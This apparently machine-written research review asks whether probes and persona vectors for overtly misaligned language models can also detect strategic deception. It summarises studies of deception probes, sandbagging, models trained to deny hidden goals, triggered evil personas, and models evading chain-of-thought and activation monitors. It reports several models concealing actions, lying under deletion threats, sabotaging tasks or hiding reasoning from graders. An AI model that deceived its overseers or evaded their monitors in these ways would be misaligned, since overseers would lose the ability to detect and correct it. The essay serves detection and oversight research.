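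Transfer was weaker in a smaller model. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B using the role-play data. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading tests and 0.606 on sandbagging. Under the assumptions of the invented example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.706 would catch about 6% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate.

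In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had models play a social deception game in which hidden impostors have to avoid being identified. The game gives the models a reason to lie over many turns, and nobody tells them which lies to tell. Probes trained on a data set in which models had to pretend to be dishonest achieved an AUROC above 0.95 in the game, even when applied only to the deceptive statement and not to the reasoning before it.

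They also found two autoencoder features that detected deception well, but steering with them didn't make the model lie less. So features that recognise strategic deception can transfer without controlling the deception, much like the feature for invented places that Galeone and colleagues found in Gemma.

### Directions for discreet deceivers

Mahadik and Skapars came closest to testing whether a direction for a type of character can detect deception. They had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive personas, including a spin doctor, a cover-up operator and a plausible denier, and seven honest ones, including a whistleblower, a fact checker and an archivist. The default assistant served as a reference. Each persona answered ten questions about what to disclose, such as whether a review of a failure should include factors that trace back to the speaker's own choices.

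The researchers averaged the activations at layer 14 over each persona's answers to get one vector per persona, then subtracted the mean of these vectors from each. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors varied most, called PC1. This step used no labels, but PC1 still separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones.

The default assistant was close to the honest group, and playing even a discreet deceiver moved Llama away from its default state. This is mild evidence against the suggestion that a deceiver could keep sounding like the assistant without changing the assistant persona feature. However, an instruction to be a spin doctor probably has a larger effect than a private reason to mislead.

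The separation isn't very surprising, because the researchers chose two opposed groups of characters. They then tested whether the directions worked on five existing deception data sets, which include role-play, instructed lies, a conversational game and choices under pressure. They projected each answer's average activation onto PC1, or onto the difference between the average deceptive and average honest personas. Both directions gave useful scores without training on those data sets.

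The persona directions also helped ordinary probes transfer between data sets. Mahadik and Skapars trained probes on one data set and tested them on another, and the probes usually did better when their only input was the answer's position along the first three persona components. The gains were largest for pairs of data sets where a probe given the full activation had done badly, while a few pairs that already worked well got worse. The restriction probably helps because it removes information about topic and format that a probe could otherwise rely on instead of deception.

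Some of the test sets are small. The smallest has 40 examples, and an AUROC of 0.8 on a balanced set of that size has a margin of error of about ±0.14. Results for Llama 3-8B broadly agreed, but the paper treats them as secondary because the persona directions were built using answers from the 3B model.

None of the eight deceptive personas is openly villainous. For example, the plausible denier gives half-disclosures that are technically defensible, and the handler controls timing and emphasis. GPT-4o's toxic persona is much cruder, and Anthropic's evil vector comes from visibly evil answers. So the study shows that a direction for a type of character can detect deception if the character is a deceiver, but it doesn't test whether an evil vector could.

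### The untested "evil" vector

Four searches of preprints found no experiment that used an "evil" vector, or a direction from emergently misaligned models, to detect strategic deception. They didn't cover blogs or news, so such a test may exist.

The evil vector raises many false alarms even when used to detect emergent misalignment, the behaviour it should detect best. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reconstructed the vector as a detector and reported an AUROC of 0.939. The vector missed only 3.7% of the misaligned cases but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the others. A monitor that combined several traits missed 1.8% and raised false alarms on 2.0%.

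Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) compare evil and dishonesty in *Knowingly Wrong*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sports that had no harmful content, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest maths errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones.

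The researchers then measured how far each model had moved along eight persona vectors while it answered neutral questions. The models moved most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and less along the vector for evil. Although these models had become openly misaligned, the larger shift was towards traits one would expect in a deceiver.

This partly supports the shared-axis argument, but the training data may explain the result. The models had learned to state falsehoods, and the same three traits were already stronger in the more wrong training sets before any fine-tuning. The models' false answers also served no goal, so their dishonesty wasn't strategic.

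A second experiment tested whether it mattered that the model disbelieved what it was saying. For 12 recent events, the researchers created two sets of training examples that asserted the same false outcome. They generated one set by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it, and the other by giving the model a coherent story in which the outcome was true. They removed the instructions and the story before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the examples generated with the story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events.

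The models that became most misaligned were those that, according to a truthfulness probe, still represented the true outcome while stating the false one. The correlation was 0.96 in the version without a coherent story. Perhaps learning to state things it represents as false pushes a model towards open misalignment, though a correlation across a dozen facts can't establish that. The persona vectors, including evil, detected the falsehood but gave both training sets similar scores, so they couldn't be used to predict which set would cause more misalignment.

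### A deception probe on an openly hostile model

The opposite experiment tests a probe for deceptive intent on overt hostility. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you" while remaining helpful on other subjects. One version, which he calls the Liar, gave this answer without any reasoning. The other, the Fanatic, first wrote a justification, for example that the weight loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both versions were openly hostile, so the Liar is a case of overt misalignment despite its name.

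Haralambiev built a probe from yes and no answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and applied it at the end of the prompt, before the model answered. In layers 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%. A probe for hidden bad intent can therefore respond to open hostility. But it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time in those layers and 83% in layers 10 to 15.

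He argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it considers right, and that the Fanatic has no such conflict because it has come to see hostility as protective. One of his controls makes this explanation less convincing, because a sincere belief shouldn't depend on how its justification is worded. A second probe always missed the Fanatic when the model wrote its own justification, but always caught it when he supplied one with the same meaning. On a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1, the Fanatic's own text scored 10.05, far outside the range on which he had calibrated the probe.

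Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect this kind of misalignment if the rule that triggers it is complex enough. The proof relies on functions whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, so it shows that an outsider couldn't predict from the prompts alone which ones would trigger hostility. But a probe reads the model's activations, and the weights that produce those activations contain the key. A model about to write "I hate you" has to represent that choice somewhere, so the proof doesn't seem to rule out a probe that reads it.

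### Why probes fail on unfamiliar lies

Probes often fail to transfer even from one kind of lie to another. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on three kinds of prompted deception in Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC in the largest model.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
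|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-played deception | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's own belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If an evil vector failed to detect strategic deception, that wouldn't show that malice and deception are especially different, because even two kinds of lie can look unrelated by the same test.

Kumar considered four hypotheses about how a model encodes deception:

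- **A single direction.** The first principal component alone gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, so he rejects this hypothesis.
- **A subspace of several dimensions.** Five components gave 0.91 to 0.99, but none of them stood out from chance in a permutation test. He calls the support weak.
- **A cone**, in which deception can point in several directions but not in their opposites. His tests were inconclusive.
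- **A side effect of entropy**, the model's uncertainty about its next word. Correcting for entropy changed the AUROC by at most 0.004, so he rejects this too.

The rejection of the fourth hypothesis is convincing, but the test of the first is flawed. The first principal component is the direction along which activations vary most, which needn't be the direction that best separates lies from honest answers. Kumar's ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the false answers. The poor transfer between kinds of deception is better evidence against a universal direction.

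The probe's average AUROC also fell, from 0.993 to 0.485, when Kumar told the 27B model to write in eight different styles, including those of a pirate, a robot and a poet. After he added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the probe scored 0.983 on the other four. He concludes that the original training data were too narrow, but much of the recovery seems to come from the choice of layer. The retrained probe used a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored about 0.92.

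These probes may not detect lies at all. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive factual answers, the model had ignored its instructions and told the truth. The probe flagged these answers as readily as the real lies, so it may have learned to recognise an instruction to deceive. *Rift* (2026) has a similar problem. Its probes transferred perfectly between lies about different subjects, but all the lies shared a prompt template that the probes could have recognised. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also argues that instructed lies may be closer to role-play than to real deception.

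Two kinds of misbehaviour may share features even if a detector trained on one does poorly on the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement in Llama 3.3 70B. The probes transferred well among the five kinds and to most existing tests of honesty, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the data together worked on everything, including the sycophantic lies.

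A general direction therefore existed, but training on one kind of lie didn't find it. There may be many directions that training could find. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly found a direction that encoded deception, removed it and searched again, which yielded between 20 and nearly 100 directions, depending on the model.

Ying and colleagues could predict which probes would transfer by using a modified cosine. For probe directions w₁ and w₂ it is

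w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂),

where Σ records how the test data vary. This gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly differ. It explained 98% of the variation in transfer performance, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

In the earlier toy case of two data sets with swapped variances, B's probe kept 38% of the advantage over chance that A's own probe had on data set A. The ordinary cosine between the two probes was only 0.22, while the modified cosine was 0.39, much closer to the 38% retained. Studies that compare misalignment and deception directions by ordinary cosine could therefore easily underestimate how well a detector would transfer.

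Steering Llama 3.1 8B along the general direction made the model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, while steering along most of the directions specific to one kind of truth helped a little. Similarly, a detector that recognised both malice and deception could depend on a direction that causes neither.

Yoo and Skapars looked for the part of their role-play data that would transfer to insider trading and sandbagging. Using labelled examples from each test, they selected 8 to 15 principal components on average and trained a probe on the role-play data using only those components. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider trading test, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Most of the components that the original probe relied on heavily were not among those that transferred.

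A developer wouldn't normally have labelled examples of the deception it was worried about, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component and guess which would generalise. This raised the insider trading score to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only to 0.662. Acted and strategic deception seem to share fairly abstract features in this model. A probe can miss these features because surface details separate its training examples more easily.

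A truth probe can also score very low because it has learned to track the answer the model is expected to give instead of the true one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on a game that rewarded it for telling a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. He trained a truth probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. On conversations with rivals, where they always differ, the probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006.

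The probe may have failed because it had learned to read the expected answer, not because the model had hidden or lost the truth. The expected answer for a rival is the opposite of the truth, so such a probe would get almost every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. In a related test on Llama 3.1 8B, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival conversations.

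The game states the bit in the prompt, so the successful probe may only be detecting a stored copy of it. Jayabahu's argument is a reason for caution about scores like Kumar's 0.15, although he doesn't claim to explain failures in other studies. A score that far below chance means the probe is detecting something related to deception, but with the sign reversed.

### Turning misconduct into a lie

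More varied training data seem to solve part of the problem. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. It counts an example as positive if the model makes a statement it believes to be false, whatever its intent, so the probes are not meant to detect statements that are misleading but true.

Their probes can still detect misconduct that involves no lie. After each action by a coding agent, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". If the agent has been working on a hidden task, "no" is false, and the probe should respond to it.

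On SHADE-Arena, a set of tests that give agents a secret side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. A lie detector can thus recognise sabotage when a follow-up question leads the agent to lie about it. The same method might work on an emergently misaligned model, but the main evaluations didn't include one.

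Part of the probes' training data points to a possible link between the two behaviours. Models rarely lie spontaneously, so the researchers wrote long transcripts in which the assistant behaved disreputably and had a model write the next reply, which was often a lie. This suggests that models can be led to lie by a context in which the assistant has a bad character, but also that the probes may have learned to recognise disreputable characters as well as falsehoods.

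Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, trained by them or by other researchers to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. On five of the eight, the probes distinguished false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. But a much simpler method, measuring how likely the model was to admit that it had answered untruthfully, worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the most flexible probe.

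When one version's instructions identified the user as an enterprise customer, it steered questions about computing hardware towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denied doing so when asked. With free-tier users it behaved like the original model. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of its denials to enterprise users but only 2% of its denials to free-tier users, although the weights were identical.

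Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character shown to free users in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal. They warn that if a model misbehaves only when a malicious persona is active, a probe may detect nothing the rest of the time. An evil vector measured on harmless prompts would probably fail for the same reason.

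## Do the experiments capture deliberate deception or acted deception?

Researchers got many of the models discussed so far to deceive by giving them a role, such as a spin doctor, a hidden impostor or a trader under pressure. An actor who plays a swindler says false things without trying to fool the audience. A model that treats its prompt as a script may be doing the same, and its activations may then reflect the acting more than any attempt to mislead.

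The problem is especially serious for persona features because they represent characters. The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o is strongly active during role-play jailbreaks. If researchers asked GPT-4o to play a con man and the latent became more active, they couldn't tell whether the cause was the deception or the request for a disreputable character. The result wouldn't show whether deception overlaps with overt misalignment when a model deceives without being asked. A negative result would be ambiguous too, since a model that is only acting might not activate the features that are active in real deception.

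### What a valid example needs

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a paper from Google DeepMind researchers, argues that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. Each example has to be clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and labelling it requires knowing what the model believes and wants. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety, and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain. If a model contradicts itself in a pure conversation, there is also no separate action to show which statement it believes.

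Researchers distinguish several levels of deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by how it looks. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and this is the level that matters for strategic deception. One way to tell a learned habit from a deliberate bluff is to change what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining at a sceptical owner, it is probably following a habit. Researchers can run similar tests on a model by changing its prompt.

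Without such tests, even successful deception can be hard to classify. One model learned to summarise loan applications under a reward that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It began describing the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model might have planned this, or it might have learned a reflex of describing some applicants harshly. The DeepMind researchers think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow.

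A model may give a false answer only because it was told to lie, or because it read a description of its situation as a request to act it out. In one scenario from MASK, the honesty benchmark that Hu and colleagues used, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it wrote the answer like a scene from a novel, with the agent snapping to attention and hiding his adrenaline.

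The insider trading experiment has a similar weakness, because the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. In a third example, a user told Gemma 3 27B that the right answer to a biology question would help him build a weapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma gave a wrong letter, then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Deliberate deception would presumably not include this admission.

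### Do models find the scenarios plausible?

The DeepMind researchers showed several Google models the system prompts from six parts of MASK, along with prompts from real applications as a control, and asked whether the models would be likely to encounter such prompts in real use. Every model except Gemma judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than the control prompts, and the larger, newer models generally judged them least plausible.

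A yes-or-no question about realism may itself make a model more likely to label a prompt unrealistic, so the researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the most likely job of each prompt's writer. It very often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning researcher or engineer for MASK prompts, but rarely did so for the real prompts.

Gemini can recognise that the scenarios look artificial, but this doesn't show that it represented them as artificial when it lied. People can also think a situation is unlikely and still respond to it sincerely.

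In another test, the researchers waited until Gemini had answered, then told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. In MASK scenarios, this almost always made it drop the character and identify itself as Gemini. But when the system prompt had stated that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept claiming to be Qwen unless the researchers gave it convincing contrary evidence or used prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When they had only asked it to pretend to be Qwen, the message was enough to make it drop the claim.

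The DeepMind researchers conclude that a plausible prompt can change what a model believes. If so, Gemini's claim to be Qwen is better described as an honest mistake than as a lie or a performance. This is a problem for methods like MASK's, which assume that pressure doesn't change what a model believes.

MASK is also the benchmark on which Llama 3.1-8B became less honest after training on bad advice. Acting doesn't easily explain the whole change, since the differently trained versions faced the same scenarios, but the training may have made Llama more likely to stay in a role. The plausibility tests covered only Google's models. Of these, Gemma was the most inclined to treat the scenarios as plausible, so a small Llama model may well do so more than Gemini does.

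### A deception feature that is active during harmless role-play

Evidence from Claude Opus 4.5 suggests that acting can activate a deception feature. Anthropic tracked a feature it labelled "fraud/deception". The feature is active on descriptions of scams, often ones in which someone assumes a false identity, and it makes words such as "fake" and "disguise" more likely in the output. Anthropic found that the feature was also often active when a prompt asked Claude to play a human.

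The feature was active when a user wanted to practise customer service conversations for call centre training, which deceived nobody. In another case, the instructions did call for deception, because Claude was always supposed to make the people it wrote to think it was human. But the feature was already active on an earlier instruction to write empathetic, professional emails. In a third case, it was active on descriptions of the character's human attributes.

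Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 had learned some connection between role-play and deception. Anthropic's benign interpretation was that the model was considering whether the role-play might be deceptive so that it could refuse if necessary. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model regarded the role-play itself as deceptive. That would make some sense, because an AI that speaks as a human presents itself as something it isn't.

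These are three selected examples, so they don't show how common the pattern is. But they still make this feature a doubtful measure of lying in any experiment that casts the model as a person, because the feature could be active from the first line of the prompt, before the model has had a chance to lie.

Acting could also hide a feature that researchers expect to find. Anthropic compared an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 with the final model on several misalignment tests. A storytelling feature had the second-largest rise in activity on the tests of blackmail and of framing someone for a crime, and the eighth-largest on a test of sabotaging research. Several features related to harmful content became less active. Anthropic isn't sure what this means, but suggests that the model may have increasingly treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories. In that case, low activity in harm-related features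 during a test would be weak evidence of how active they would be when the stakes look real.

### Lying under threat and lying in a role

Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, studied two ways of getting QwQ-32B to lie. This model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the first experiment, they asked it about simple facts, such as whether Malawi is a country, and warned it that telling the truth would get it deleted while lying would keep it running. It lied at least 60% of the time in every subject area.

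The second experiment gave the model a job and a guilty secret. For example, it was a prison guard who smuggled contraband, and a user asked why inmates were getting drugs. The model was told either to be honest or that it could choose whether to be honest. Another model scored the answers from 0 (truthful) to 1 (completely deceptive).

They extracted a separate direction from each experiment. For the threat direction, they used 400 statements. For each one, they subtracted the activation at the end of a neutral prompt from the activation at the end of a threatening one, then took the first principal component of all the differences. For the role direction, they compared instructing the model to be honest with letting it choose. They then steered the model in settings where it was free to lie or tell the truth.

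| Setting | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, free to choose | None | 0% lies |
| Simple facts, free to choose | Threat direction added | 40% lies |
| Role with a secret, told to be honest | None | Average score 0.53 |
| Role with a secret, free to choose | None | Average score 0.70 |
| Role with a secret, free to choose | Towards honesty | Average score 0.59 |
| Role with a secret, free to choose | Away from honesty | Average score 0.83 |

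The researchers never compared the two directions with each other, so the study can't show whether the model represents lying under threat and lying in a role similarly. They also didn't compare either direction with one for overt misalignment. A cosine between the two deception directions would have been hard to interpret, because one contrasts a threat with no threat and the other contrasts two instructions about honesty.

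The threat direction may not represent deception. Wang, Zhang and Sun report that it detected deception with 89% accuracy, but they tested it on threatening prompts and on prompts that left the choice to the model. QwQ never lied in response to the second kind, so a direction that detected only the threat would also have scored well.

The steering results are harder to explain this way, since the model lied with no threat present. But in one published transcript, it reasoned that the user wanted it to lie, so it should. The researchers had derived the steering direction from threats to the model's survival, yet here it apparently made the model obedient. In other transcripts, the model reasoned its way to the true answer and then gave the false one.

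One example from the role experiment has an odd connection to emergent misalignment. A user asked the model, which was playing a contractor, why a wall was sagging after a renovation. Without steering, the model blamed unexpected settling in the foundation. When the researchers steered it away from honesty, it joked that the wall was "settling into its new personality" and admitted to possibly removing some support beams. The joking answer scored higher for deception (0.95 against 0.8), though the first answer would probably fool more people.

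This reply sounds a lot like the sarcastic bad advice that several misalignment features in GPT-4o represent. It is only one transcript, and strong steering can produce strange results, but it suggests that steering a model away from honesty can bring out a flippant character when the aim was to get a better liar.

In an appendix, Wang, Zhang and Sun compare lying under threat with instructed lying in earlier studies. When those studies told a model to lie, the difference between its activations on true and false statements gradually reversed in the late layers. In QwQ under threat, the difference shrank but did not reverse. The researchers suggest this may reflect a moral conflict. A more mundane explanation is that QwQ may not yet have settled on an answer, because they measured its activations at the end of the prompt, before it had started to reason.

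### The assistant may be a character too

The role-play objection depends on there being a sincere model behind the performance. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, much as a novelist does. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which is the one users mostly talk to. If that is right, a chat model's ordinary conduct is also a kind of acting, so the fact that a lie is acted doesn't show that it works differently inside the model.

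They predict that when the Assistant deceives someone, the model will represent this in much the same way as it represents deceptive people in its pre-training text. As evidence, they cite the finding that autoencoders trained on a model before chat training usually still work afterwards. Features for secrecy and sarcasm that are active on human writing also make the Assistant secretive or sarcastic when researchers add them to the model's activations.

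Marks and colleagues also report that the "evil" persona vector can be broken down into autoencoder features, including ones for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. This connects the evil vector to misleading people, though openly evil characters are often manipulative too.

In one example from the essay, acting and deceiving are hard to tell apart. The researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a line about being careful not to reveal its secret goal. The model then wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, planned to hide this, and gave a friendly answer that didn't mention it. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal, a cliché of stories about dangerous AI. But the model did plan to conceal something and carried out the plan. With access to real tools, a model playing this character could do the same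 damage as one that sincerely wanted paperclips.

The reply is limited because Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their account explains what AI assistants do. Acted and sincere behaviour can also share machinery without being identical. What a model learns from bad behaviour depends greatly on whether someone requested it. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same code doesn't when the user in the training prompts explicitly asks for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

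There is also some evidence of a difference in activations. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes for true and false statements to study models that spoke as historical figures. Prompts, examples and fine-tuning could all make models play these characters without substantially changing how they represented truth. Emergent misalignment caused larger and broader changes. This suggests that it alters a model internally more than ordinary role-play does, at least in how the model represents truth.

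In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) point out that this study put the false statements in the user's messages, so the models might never have made those statements themselves. They collected 8,916 answers written by three models, half as a normal assistant and half as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then placed both true and false answers after the same character's prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the role.

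In Llama 3.3 70B, this lowered the AUROC of one earlier probe from 0.862 to 0.438. That probe's training data contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. In another test, where the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. The earlier probes seem to have learned partly to detect whether an answer follows instructions. A new probe, whose training data included instructions to answer wrongly, scored 0.976 on the characters' answers.

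Llama's activations therefore still distinguish true from false while it speaks as a conspiracy theorist. But a deliberate liar would also need to keep track of the truth, so a truth probe can't distinguish lying from acting. The difference is whether the model is trying to mislead the person it is actually talking to, and none of these probes measures that.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

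Better controls could help when researchers have to use roles. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) adds ten roles, covering denial of knowledge, sincere ignorance and plain assertion, to the honest and deceptive characters that Mahadik and Skapars used. A character who doesn't know a fact and one who pretends not to know it can give the same answer. If the model's activations differ between the two, role-playing alone can't explain the difference. Researchers could test the toxic persona latent in the same way, by measuring it in a villain who tells the truth and a courteous official who lies.

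The study also uses a judge to grade how well the model plays its assigned role in each answer, and keeps only the answers that are fully in character. In the counts it lists, 148 of 150 answers passed for an ombudsman, but only 47 of 150 passed for a cover-up operator. Without this filter, many answers counted as acted deception would contain little deception.

Researchers could also vary how real the situation seems to the model. In its work on test awareness, Anthropic made a direction by contrasting a prompt that introduces a fictional scenario with one that introduces a real scenario. Researchers could subtract this direction while the model role-plays a lie, to test whether the lie and any persona feature active during it depend on the model treating the situation as fiction. They would also need to test subtracting random features, because Anthropic found that this also increased misaligned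 behaviour, though less strongly.

The most useful evidence would come from models that conceal things in ordinary use without being given a character to play, as Mythos Preview did in its cover-ups. The DeepMind researchers are optimistic about studying agents in realistic tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. If a toxic persona feature were active during many cases of such concealment and inactive during similar honest work, requested role-play would be a poor explanation for its activity. The researchers warn that such cases can still be hard to label, because the behaviour may be a habit learned in training.

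Unprompted cases of deception are also scarce. *AgentDecept* collected transcripts of agents working under pressure but found few real examples of concealment or equivocation. It trained probes for these behaviours on deceptive and honest dialogues that Gemini 3.8 Flash generated from 12 scenario templates, so the training data again included deception that a model had produced on instruction.

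## What would shared or separate features imply for detection and for optimism about alignment?

Real examples of strategic deception are scarce, but researchers can make a model openly malicious with a few thousand bad training examples. If the two behaviours shared features, developers could use openly malicious models to build a detector for strategic deception. If they didn't, the optimistic interpretation of emergent misalignment might apply only to models that are openly malicious. Both inferences are weaker than they first appear.

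### Why reading the reasoning may not be enough

Developers currently rely heavily on a model's chain of thought to catch misconduct, and this has become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

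These findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* is less reassuring. It predicts that reading the reasoning will very probably stop serving its current purpose within a year.

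Other developers may make the problem worse. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation between written words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts worried mainly about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, argued that others might take the technique further even if OpenAI doesn't.

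OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought. Anthropic has found a case where such audits would help. In one training episode, internal evidence suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was working out how to stop a grader from noticing certain actions, but none of this appeared in its written reasoning.

### The best case for shared features

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples. The toxic persona latent rose when only 5% of the examples (about 300 of 6,000) were bad, although the behavioural test showed no misalignment at that proportion. A developer who checked the latent would have had a warning that the behavioural test didn't give.

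The latent's activation also rose in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat without becoming openly malicious. Wang and colleagues suggest that features chosen for one kind of misalignment may help detect others, and propose an early-warning system that could combine model diffing with probes. If strategic deception used the same features, such a system might detect it without any examples of it.

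Model diffing also avoids some false alarms. A request for a villain's speech might activate the toxic persona latent in both versions of a model, and subtracting one from the other would remove much of that activity. Model diffing also requires few comparisons, so a developer who checked 200 harmless versions with a 1% false-alarm rate would have to investigate about two.

But Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit. They knew which misbehaviour to look for, a grader could easily recognise it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. Longer and more varied training could change many features at once and might require different tools.

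A bad persona can also be inactive during the audit. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that had learned to act evil only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its evil behaviour and its activity along the evil persona vector rose sharply with the trigger and otherwise stayed near baseline. An audit without the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues think ambitious audits before release will require a better understanding of when different personas are active.

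### How many alerts would be real?

A developer could instead monitor the model while people use it, when a bad persona might become active. This means checking a very large number of episodes, nearly all of them honest.

Suppose that 1 episode in 100,000 is deceptive, and that a detector catches 95% of the deceptive episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Of 10 million episodes, 100 are deceptive, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags about 100,000 honest episodes, so only about 1 alert in 1,050 is real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

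pc / (pc + (1 − p)f),

where p is the share of episodes that are deceptive, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate.

| Deceptive episodes | Share caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 1,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 1% | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18.9% | 1% | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | 0.001% | 1 in 2 |

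The assumed rate of deception is realistic, and perhaps too high. In Anthropic's internal testing, early versions of Mythos Preview tried to conceal actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden in fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher in other settings. The true rate could also be higher because these figures include only detected concealment.

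Catching 95% at that false-alarm rate is probably optimistic. The 18.9% in the table comes from the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, with false alarms allowed on 1% of honest turns. When *AgentDecept* allowed them on 2%, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts, so the result depends heavily on the threshold.

A detector with so many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. In the first row of the table, a flagged episode is about 95 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one. Running a second detector with the same accuracy and independent errors on the flagged episodes would leave 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so 1 alert in 12 would be real.

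The two detectors' errors might not be independent, though. If both relied on the same persona feature, whatever caused one to fail would probably cause the other to fail too. So features shared across many kinds of misconduct could make it easier to build a first detector but harder to find a second one that would correct its mistakes.

A shared feature would also be a single point of failure for detection. Haralambiev cites experiments by Gupta and Jenner showing that researchers can train models to disguise their internal states from a probe. If a developer used one persona feature to detect every kind of misalignment, a model that learned to suppress that feature could evade detection for all of them.

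Hollinsworth and colleagues also warn that false alarms may make their probes hard to use in practice. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probes still outperformed the alternatives they tested. For the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after a sabotage attempt began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher with the best probe than with a text monitor. However, they set each threshold using the honest steps from the same test, which a developer monitoring new tasks couldn't do.

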